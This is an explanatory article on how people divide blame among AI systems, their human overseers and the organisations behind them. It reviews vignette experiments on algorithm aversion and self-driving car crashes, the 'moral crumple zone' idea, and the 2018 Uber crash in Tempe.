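# Who the public blames when AI and its human overseers fail

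## What is compared when people blame a human or a machine

When an AI system contributes to a harm, a person is usually involved too, such as the driver of a self-steering car or a judge who was given a risk score. Psychologists and legal scholars study how the public divides blame between the system, that person and the organisations behind them. Some hold that people judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same error, others that the human involved takes most of the blame, and others that blame goes to whoever broke a norm, human or not. They disagree partly because they compare different things but describe the results in the same words.

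*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract, describes experiments with a scenario in which a hospital uses an AI system called Astra to sort incoming patients by urgency. Astra gives a low priority to a patient who needs immediate treatment. A nurse is on duty, but nobody corrects the error, and the patient dies, although prompt care would have prevented the death. The abstract lists four parties who might bear some responsibility: Astra, the nurse who operates it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

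### Causation, blame, fault and liability

All four parties helped cause the death, which would probably not have happened without them. An ambulance crew that happened to choose this hospital over another would also be a cause in this sense, but nobody would blame the crew. Causation concerns what made a difference to the outcome, while blame is a moral judgment that an agent is at fault for the harm, which requires more than a causal link. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is fundamentally a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Hieronymi, who holds that it is primarily a judgment, with Wallace, who sees it mainly as an emotion. Experiments that ask people to rate blame on a numerical scale mostly capture the judgment.

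Legal fault is the share of wrongdoing that a court or juror assigns to a party. In American law, a finding of negligence generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. In an experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained mock jurors on three simpler tests: whether the party took less care than a reasonable party would have, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. After applying these tests to the triage case, a juror might assign 30% of the fault to the nurse and 70% to the hospital. The juror cannot assign any to Astra, however much they blame it, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant.

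Liability is the duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can differ greatly from fault. Suppose the patient's family has lost $100,000. If the nurse is the hospital's employee, vicarious liability (an employer's responsibility for an employee's wrongs) adds her 30% to the hospital's 70%, and the hospital owes the full sum. Under another rule, joint and several liability, the family may collect the full sum from any one defendant who is at least partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a rich defendant at 1% fault who pays for a poorer one at 98%.

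Some liability does not require fault. If a European hospital had bought Astra from a vendor, the vendor might owe compensation for a defect even if it had been careful. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) is based on "liability without fault" for defective products, and "product" now includes software, according to a European Parliament summary. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier.

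Researchers use these words differently. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" and "fault" interchangeably for what their mock jurors decide. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, treats fault, proximate cause, factual cause, blame and legal liability as separate terms and tests people's reactions under each. It therefore helps to check which question participants answered when reading any finding about "responsibility".

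### How people arrive at blame

The best-known account of the steps from a bad event to a judgment of blame is the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*. They propose that an observer works through a series of questions, and that each answer determines which question comes next:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm? A patient in danger waited too long, so yes.
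2. Did an agent cause it? If nobody did, the observer may feel sad or angry, but blame has no target. Even a modest causal contribution is enough to go on to the next question.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons can reduce blame to a minimum, and bad ones push it towards the maximum.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented the event (obligation), and could the agent have prevented it (capacity)? Capacity covers both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it.

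By any ordinary account the triage death was unintentional, so blame depends mostly on obligation and capacity to prevent it. The nurse's obligation is clear from her job, but her capacity is uncertain. She may have seen the patient and had time to think, or she may have had forty scores on a screen and no view of the waiting room. For the IT staff, the questions are whether they should have tested Astra on patients like this one beforehand and whether they could have spotted the flaw. The board is even further removed from the death, but it could be judged on the intentional path for a different act. If it knowingly bought a less accurate system, an observer would want to know why, and would assign a different amount of blame if the reason was "to save money" than if it was "to shorten a dangerous queue".

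The model is hard to apply to Astra. Malle and colleagues hold that an agent is blameworthy only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Infants do not meet this condition. The model does not settle whether observers think a triage program meets it, or blame the program without considering the question, so that has to be tested by experiment. Someone who blames Astra may also actually be blaming the people who built it.

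The model distinguishes blame from related reactions. People can be angry at the weather, and they can call an act wrong without giving a reason, but someone who blames a person in public has to be able to back it up with facts about that person, such as what she knew or could have done. Malle and colleagues call this backing "warrant". The model also allows for the steps to be automatic, for an observer to learn several answers at once, and for any of the answers to be mistaken.

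The order of the steps is disputed. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replied that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other, with both depending on what people imagine might have happened instead. If that is right, an observer who already thinks badly of the nurse may see her inaction as more of a cause. Avery describes a similar, long-running dispute among legal scholars over "proximate cause", the kind of cause that counts for legal responsibility. Formalists think descriptive inquiry can determine what the proximate cause is, while realists think the answer depends partly on who seems responsible.

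### Acting, failing to act, and the loop

Obligation and capacity depend on each party's role. Commission means causing harm by acting, as when Astra assigns the wrong priority. Omission means allowing harm by failing to act, as when a nurse sees the score and doesn't correct it.

Whether the nurse's own error counts as an act or an omission depends on how the hospital has set up her oversight of the AI. *In the loop, out of sync* divides these arrangements into the standard three types.

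With a human in the loop, Astra's score takes effect only when the nurse authorises it. If she approves a wrong score, she has acted, even if she only clicked a button.

With a human on the loop, the scores take effect automatically while the nurse watches, and she may step in. Her typical error is failing to correct a bad score.

When the human is out of the loop, the hospital in effect gives up control once the system is running. The nurse may still be on the ward, but she has no part in the classification.

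Designers can divide the same task between a human and a machine in several ways. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, for instance, proposes three ways of dividing simulated medical triage between an expert and an artificial agent, each giving the agent a different degree of autonomy. The labels describe who has the formal power to intervene, but not whether the nurse has the time and information to use it, or whether the public cares about the difference, which the triage experiments were partly designed to find out.

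### Three comparisons

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write two or more versions of a short case that differ in one feature, then randomly assign readers to a version. Since the groups should otherwise be alike on average, a difference in their answers suggests that the changed feature caused it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo tested whether an AI draws more blame when it seems more human. Some readers got a plain account of an AI system that decided the order in which a university's medical workers received COVID-19 vaccines. Others got the same account, except that the AI was named Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and owned a dog.

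The method isolates one feature at a time, but readers judge a paragraph about strangers, usually online, and have nothing at stake. Joo acknowledges that their answers may differ from their reactions to a real incident. A vignette also presents as settled some facts that the parties to a real case would dispute for months, such as that the death was preventable.

Researchers use vignettes to make at least three comparisons between humans and machines:

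- **The solo comparison** sets a machine acting alone against a human acting alone. One group reads that Astra misjudged the patient, another that a nurse did, with no other decision-maker in either story.
- **The same-incident comparison** sets the machine against the human when both had a part in one event. Every reader sees Astra and the nurse together and judges both.
- **The partner comparison** sets a human paired with a machine against a human paired with another human. The nurse does the same thing in each version, and only her partner changes.

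People tend to run these together. "People blame the machine more" could be an answer to the solo comparison, and "people blame the human more" could be an answer to either of the others, without any contradiction. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose readers rate each party from 0 (no blame) to 100 (the most possible), and the averages come out like this:

| Who handles the patient | Blame for the nurse | Blame for the other party |
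|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | – | Astra: 70 |
| The nurse alone | 60 | – |
| Astra scores, the nurse supervises | 65 | Astra: 45 |
| A colleague scores, the nurse supervises | 55 | Colleague: 55 |

Readers blame Astra more than the nurse when each acts alone (70 against 60), but they blame the nurse more when both are involved in the same incident (65 against 45). They also blame the nurse more beside Astra (65) than beside a colleague (55). These results are compatible because Astra's rating depends on who else is involved. The path model would explain this. When a nurse is present, readers see someone with an obvious duty and perhaps the means to prevent the harm, so Astra may look less like the party that should have known better. Readers may also just be using the scale differently. The 70 and the 60 come from different groups of readers, each judging only one party, so 70 might mean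 "bad, for a computer". In a shared incident, the same reader rates both parties on one scale.

The same-incident comparison is also complicated, because the human and the machine usually do different jobs. Astra scores and the nurse supervises, so a gap of 20 points might arise because she is human or because she was the last one able to stop the error. Swapping the roles helps separate these explanations. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) does this for judgments of causation. In one version, an AI instructs a person to make money by hacking bank accounts and the person does it; in another, the two trade places. A human and a machine can also contribute to the same harm while each acts autonomously, and *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) separates these cases from supervised ones.

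The partner comparison avoids the problem of unequal jobs, as long as the two stories otherwise match. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, describe a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or a human colleague, and the task and the error are the same in both versions. Avery compares a handoff from a machine to a human with a handoff from one human to another.

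*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) supports all three comparisons because its studies included six versions of who was in control: a human driver alone, a machine driver alone, a human with a machine as monitor, a machine with a human as monitor, two humans, and two machines. The studies combined these with two kinds of fatal crash. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into a pedestrian, so only the monitor errs, by acting. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stays on a deadly course and the monitor lets it happen, so both err by failing to act. Depending on the study and version, "the machine" that participants judged was the car, the company that made it or its programmer.

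### Shares of 100% and separate ratings

The form of the question can also create a difference. Awad and colleagues asked about each driver separately, so a participant could give both drivers 90 on the 100-point scales for blame and for causing the death. They then pooled the two kinds of answer. Nyilasy and colleagues used a fixed-sum measure, in which the shares have to add up to 100%. Their sliders had one team member at each end, so moving responsibility towards the human moved it away from the partner.

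Suppose the nurse's rating in the table were 55 beside Astra as well as beside the colleague. Readers would then think equally badly of her in both cases, but her share of the blame would be 55% beside Astra (55 out of 100 points) and 50% beside the colleague (55 out of 110). The five-point difference arises only because readers blame Astra (45) less than they blame the colleague (55). A researcher who had only the slider responses would see responsibility shift to the human and couldn't tell whether anyone thought worse of her.

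A party's share of the blame also depends on which other parties are listed. Adding the IT staff at 60 and the board at 40 to the incident with Astra brings the total of the ratings to 200. The nurse's share then falls from 55% to 27.5%, although nobody's view of her conduct has changed. Blame as a moral judgment need not shrink when more parties are added. If a second nurse had also seen the wrong score and ignored it, that would hardly make the first nurse half as careless.

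Joo used both formats. She asked participants to divide 100% of the blame in two studies and to give separate seven-point ratings in another, to avoid biases that a forced choice might introduce. She cautions that her conclusions are sensitive to how she measured blame. Fixed-sum questions are still useful because jurors who apportion fault in percentages face the same constraint. Separate ratings are the safer way to find out whether a machine's presence makes people think worse of the human working alongside it.

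## The view that machines are judged more harshly for the same error

Suppose Astra and a nurse each triage patients alone for a year, and each misjudges one patient in the same way. According to a common view in psychology, people will lose more confidence in Astra than in the nurse, even if Astra has the better record overall. They expect a machine to apply the same rule every time, so one wrong answer looks like a sign of more to come. They may think the nurse was just tired, and that she can learn from the mistake.

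This view grew out of research on forecasting. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical rules predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than people did. Experts were reluctant to believe it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) proposed one reason for such reluctance, using the example of a commuter who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would dismiss the mistake if the detour had been their own idea, but many would hesitate to rely again on a GPS device that had suggested it. Researchers now use the term "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

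### Losing confidence after an error

Dietvorst and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with real data and real money. In one of them, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. First, some participants saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results, some made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

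People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better bet in every condition of every study. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model beat the human. The pattern also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment was not the only cause. It appeared again in a different task, ranking American states by airline passengers, where the humans made nearly twice as much error as the model. Among people who had seen the model win, the effect was not statistically clear in one airline study, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036 participants.

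Confidence ratings moved in the same direction. In the admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. The difference is about 0.7 in Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Four studies tested whether seeing human forecasts go wrong lowered confidence in the human, and only one found a reliable drop.

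Another measure from the larger airline study is less lopsided. Participants estimated how many of the 50 states the model, and they themselves, would rank exactly right:

| Forecaster | Estimate with no results seen | Estimate after seeing that forecaster's results | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Experience halved both estimates, so people did learn from their own errors. But the estimate for the model started higher and fell further, and only the model attracted fewer bets as a result. Participants also rated the model as better at weighing information consistently, and humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. These ratings fit the idea that people see a machine's errors, but not a person's, as permanent. But Dietvorst and colleagues collected the ratings only for exploration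 and did not test whether they drove the choices.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The measure was how far they moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues asked participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise the guess after reading advice. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people (*d* = 0.42). The result was similar when participants predicted how attractive a stranger would find a potential date (*d*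 = 0.44), although surveyed researchers had expected the opposite. In a version of the airline task, 88% of participants preferred betting on the model to betting on another participant, and 66% preferred it to betting on themselves. National security professionals were the exception. They gave little weight to advice from any source and forecast less accurately than lay people who had the algorithm's advice.

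The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, their participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants were also willing to use the model before they saw its results. People may trust an algorithm at first and then quickly abandon it. Their attitude after an error is the one relevant to blame, since people assign blame only once something has gone wrong.

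### Aversion and appreciation across many studies

Studies have since found both kinds of result, and several teams have pooled them in meta-analyses. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. People preferred AI by a small margin (*d* = 0.27) when both conditions held, and preferred humans by a larger one (*d* = −0.50) when either failed. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection as a case where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as cases where they resist it. Triage would presumably belong with diagnosis, because patients want someone to notice what is unusual about them.

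The two conditions predict averages much better than they predict individual studies. In a re-analysis without outliers in Qin and colleagues' supplement, the average for the most favourable kind of task is again 0.27, but 80% of comparable new results are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67. A new study of a task where people should prefer AI could therefore easily find that they don't.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person judging a human would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The aversion has shrunk and is close to zero in the most recent studies, particularly for judgments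 of competence. It is also smaller in more realistic experiments. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a similarly small and declining reluctance to accept AI across 287 effect sizes. The reviews cover overlapping fields, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than separate sets of experiments would be.

Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI in physical form. This disagreement matters for blame because many of the relevant experiments are about cars. Zehnle and colleagues also found above-average resistance to AI in transport and public safety. Results from cars may therefore exaggerate how harshly people would judge, for example, an AI that drafts contracts.

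### Preferring a human is not the same as blaming a machine

None of these findings is about blame. People choose a forecaster by how well they expect it to perform, whereas they blame someone for something that has already happened. A cook can throw out a faulty thermometer without blaming it, and can blame a talented colleague for a ruined dinner but still want to work with her. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people will more readily forgive an admissions committee than an admissions algorithm, but they measured bets and confidence, not forgiveness.

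In *The Blame Game* (2021), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University measured trust and blame in the same people. They gave 206 UK residents 18 vignettes each, covering six road incidents, each with three endings: a near miss, a crash that only damaged property, and a crash that also caused injury. In one incident, a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. Half the participants read that a human was driving, and half that the vehicle was fully autonomous. After each vignette, they rated how much the driver or system was to blame and whether they could rely on that driver or system to drive safely in future.

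Participants trusted the autonomous system much less than the human, but they blamed it only slightly more. The published statistics imply an effect size (*d*) of about 0.8 for trust and 0.25 for blame, averaged over all the vignettes. The difference in blame fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.075). It was clear only when the incident caused damage. After near misses, participants blamed the machine no more than the human.

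In one incident, where passengers who had just got off a stopped bus crossed the road in front of it, participants reversed the usual pattern and blamed the human driver more than the machine. They still trusted the machine less, but by a smaller margin than in the other incidents. Zhang and colleagues emphasise how closely trust and blame ratings track each other, which is true of most of their results, but the bus incident shows that people can trust a machine less without blaming it more.

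The clearest finding that people blame machines more comes from Liu and Du (2021), who studied hypothetical crashes of partly automated cars. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automated system caused a crash than to a human driver who caused one. They also thought the victim of the automated system's crash should receive more compensation, and they judged that crash to be more severe, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu and his colleagues call this "blame attribution asymmetry". This asymmetry concerns crashes that either the system or the driver caused alone. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people mainly blame the driver when both fail to avoid a crash.

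The wording of Liu and Du's vignettes may account for part of the gap. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, their fuller report on the Cardiff experiments, that Liu and Du described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests that somebody sold a defective product, while inattentiveness is a lapse most drivers recognise in themselves. The two crashes were equally severe, but readers may not have seen them as the same error.

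In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had participants read about crashes in which either a person or a self-driving car made the same mistake, such as entering an empty roundabout and hitting the centre of it. They also varied how difficult the situation was. The first experiment, with 198 people, used simple and complex situations. The second, with 317 people, added novel situations that drivers rarely meet, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

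Machines received more blame than humans in both experiments. The test statistics differ somewhat between the paper's text and its figure captions, but they imply a *d* of roughly 0.25 to 0.35. The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more than whether a human or a machine was driving. On a 100-point scale, average blame in the second experiment was about 73 for simple situations, 61 for novel ones and 47 for complex ones. In separate tests of that experiment's five stories, only two showed a significant difference in blame between machines and humans. Franklin and colleagues argue that even a small gap could matter in public life, because journalists and neighbours pass on who was more to blame without saying by how much. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, because everyone answered alone.

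By far the largest of these studies found the smallest gap. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people from several countries to act as investigators of a collision at a busy intersection, involving either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car. After reading an opening account that was deliberately vague about what had gone wrong, participants gave the self-driving car an average of 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the human driver 59.8 (*d* = 0.16).

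They then learned five more facts, each varied at random: whether the driver or car had caused the crash intentionally, whether it had wanted to, whether the crash was foreseeable, how capable the driver or car was, and whether it had tried to prevent the crash. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between car and human disappeared. This suggests that part of the harsher judgment is a default that people apply when they know little, as when they read the first headline about a crash. But the design produced some odd stories, such as a self-driving car that had wanted to crash, or a driver who had deliberately caused a crash that nobody could have foreseen. Facts this dramatic may have hidden a small difference that would remain after a more ordinary investigation.

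Earlier experiments on solo driving also had mixed results. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for injuring a pedestrian, and one from 2020 in which they blamed the cars more, particularly when the outcome was severe.

Most of this evidence predates everyday use of AI. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Dietvorst, Logg, Liu and Du, and Franklin had all published, and the Cardiff team had submitted its fuller report. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis includes no articles from after 2022. Of the blame studies described here, only Stojilović and colleagues' is recent enough that many participants may have been using chatbots regularly. Its small gap fits the decline in aversion that Zehnle and colleagues report, but a single study with an unusual scenario can't establish a trend in blame.

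### Why a machine might get more blame

The explanation closest to Dietvorst's work is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so an error violates a stronger expectation. Participants in the airline study expected the model to get 61% of the states exactly right, but it got 12%. However, Franklin and colleagues found evidence against this explanation for blame. Their participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving than when a human was (*d* = 0.24), yet they still blamed the machine more. The measure was improvised and came after the crash stories, which may have influenced the answers. Still, if people blamed machines more because they had expected fewer errors from them, participants should have rated a mistake as less likely with the machine.

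Part of the trouble is that "expect" can mean either predict or require. People could predict frequent errors from self-driving cars and still require them to be nearly perfect before allowing them on the road, a standard they don't apply to human drivers. Franklin and colleagues consider this possible. They note that participants who trusted self-driving cars more also tended to blame them more, but trust explained under 3% of the variation in blame, and no participant answered a question about what standard machines should meet.

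Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that people hold machines to a higher standard everywhere. They think people hold stereotypes about what machines and humans are each good at, and blame whoever fails at a supposed strength. People associate computers with the fast reactions a driver needs when a child darts into the road, and human experience with guessing that passengers may step out from behind a bus that has just stopped. In a follow-up experiment, the team varied the cues that an accident was coming and found that the reversal depended on how far a human driver could have foreseen the accident. The original vignettes may have strengthened these expectations by crediting the autonomous system with an "impeccable safety record", although they also described the human as an experienced driver.

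This account has to explain Franklin's findings on novel situations. Machines tend to struggle with cases unlike those in their training, so people who judge by stereotyped strengths should have blamed the machine less there, but they blamed it more. Zhang and colleagues reply that difficulty is too crude a category, because a situation can be hard in many ways that affect blame differently. The reply is reasonable, since the bus scenario contains a warning that a human would notice and a machine would miss, and a rare situation may not. But it also means that nobody can predict from a general rating of difficulty whether the human or the machine will be blamed more.

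Difficulty cannot explain the extra blame for machines. Franklin's participants gave less blame for harder situations, and they rated identical situations as harder for a machine than for a human, so they should have blamed the machine less. In terms of Malle's path model, people seem to have accepted that the machine was less able to prevent the crash without reducing its blame to match.

Effort is a more promising explanation for the gap. Stojilović and colleagues found that evidence of an attempt to prevent the crash lowered blame, and that it had a slightly larger effect than intention. None of the 14 most heavily blamed versions of their story included such an attempt. Effort reduced blame for both cars and humans, so it can't explain a difference in blame once people know the facts, but assumptions about effort could explain one before then. A reader who learns only that a taxi hit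 another car may imagine a human driver braking hard, but is less likely to imagine a computer trying to prevent the crash. That would explain why the gap appeared in the vague account and disappeared afterwards. The published results don't settle the matter, because they compare blame at the start with blame after all five facts, and any of the other four could have closed the gap.

The last candidate is the company behind the machine, where Stojilović and colleagues found their largest difference. Participants gave the taxi company 68.4 points of blame when the car drove itself and 34.8 when it had a human driver (*d* = 1.05). They gave the self-driving car's programmer 70.9 and its manufacturer 65.7, while the human driver's instructor got 21.1. Participants rated each party separately, and the car itself still received as much blame as the human driver. Franklin and colleagues, by contrast,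 assume that blame for other parties reduces the machine's own. They dismiss shared responsibility as an explanation because a machine has more people to share blame with than a human driver and should therefore receive less.

If participants had been asked to divide a fixed total of blame among the parties, the same opinions could have produced the finding that people judge machines less harshly. Only the driver or car, the taxi company and the person in the other vehicle appeared in both versions of the story. Converting their average ratings into shares of 100% would give the human driver about 57% of the blame and the self-driving car about 43%.

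The programmer's score was close to the car's, so some of the blame for the car may have been meant for the people who built it. If so, the apparently harsher standard for machines is partly a harsher standard for the firms that put them on the road. Anger at companies can't fully explain the results, however, because people also blamed the injured person in the other vehicle more when the car drove itself (26.3 points against 20.9, *d* = 0.22). Stojilović and colleagues suggest that people look beyond the vehicle for someone to blame, and that some may think self-driving cars are so capable that the other driver must have done something wrong.

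## The view that the human beside the machine takes the blame

In the crashes described so far, either a person or a machine was driving. In many real systems, the machine does most of the work while a person watches it. Another group of researchers holds that when both fail, the person takes most of the blame. The idea began with case histories of accidents, and psychologists have since tested versions of it in experiments.

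### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can end up absorbing the moral and legal responsibility, even if nobody intends it. The term refers to the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash so that the metal absorbs the force and the people inside don't. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, at the expense of the nearest human.

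The concept combines two claims: that people blame the operator, and that the operator had too little control to deserve so much of the blame. Elish supports both with well-known accidents.

In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The automatic shutdown worked, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't get in because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, and because that tank stayed full, they decided there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles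 Times* ran a front-page headline blaming "human error". A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant and recommended better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct way to end the stall, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The crash killed all 228 people on board. Airbus had already started replacing that type of sensor, though not yet on this plane. American news reports led with the pilots' failure to react.

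Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. It still meets that standard if it hands a difficult situation to someone who has rarely flown by hand and the plane crashes, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. American regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer handles. Yet decades of research on automation have found that people who monitor machines pay less attention, lose their skills and cope badly with sudden handovers.

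Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident in which the operator could see trouble coming but lacked the information or authority to deal with it.

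This account of the three accidents is plausible, but Elish chose them because they illustrate her point (or, for the Therac-25, its limits), so we can't infer from them how common the pattern is. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, which makes it hard to say how much of the blame was misplaced.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish first posted her paper in April 2016, almost two years before the accident that people now most often discuss in these terms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

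The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
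| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision, but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer left |

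The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system's errors followed from choices Uber's engineers had made. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its design didn't account for jaywalkers. The engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard to make it less severe. Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that braking on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

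Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from her phone showed it streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another. She had told investigators she was attending to the car's tablet, which showed the route and let drivers log unusual events, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

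Investigators also found that Uber had made inattention more likely. In autumn 2017, the company cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It could check drivers' behaviour on video but rarely did, and there was no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB described Vasquez's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

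According to the NTSB, the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight of drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from civil suits for damages, but a ranking that puts the driver first is easy to read as a verdict.

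Prosecutors also pursued the operator rather than Uber. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a one-page letter that gave no reasons, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and sent the case back for further review. She recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see, since the crash video probably didn't show the scene accurately. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*). Herzberg's family had reached a private settlement with Uber two weeks after the crash.

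In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

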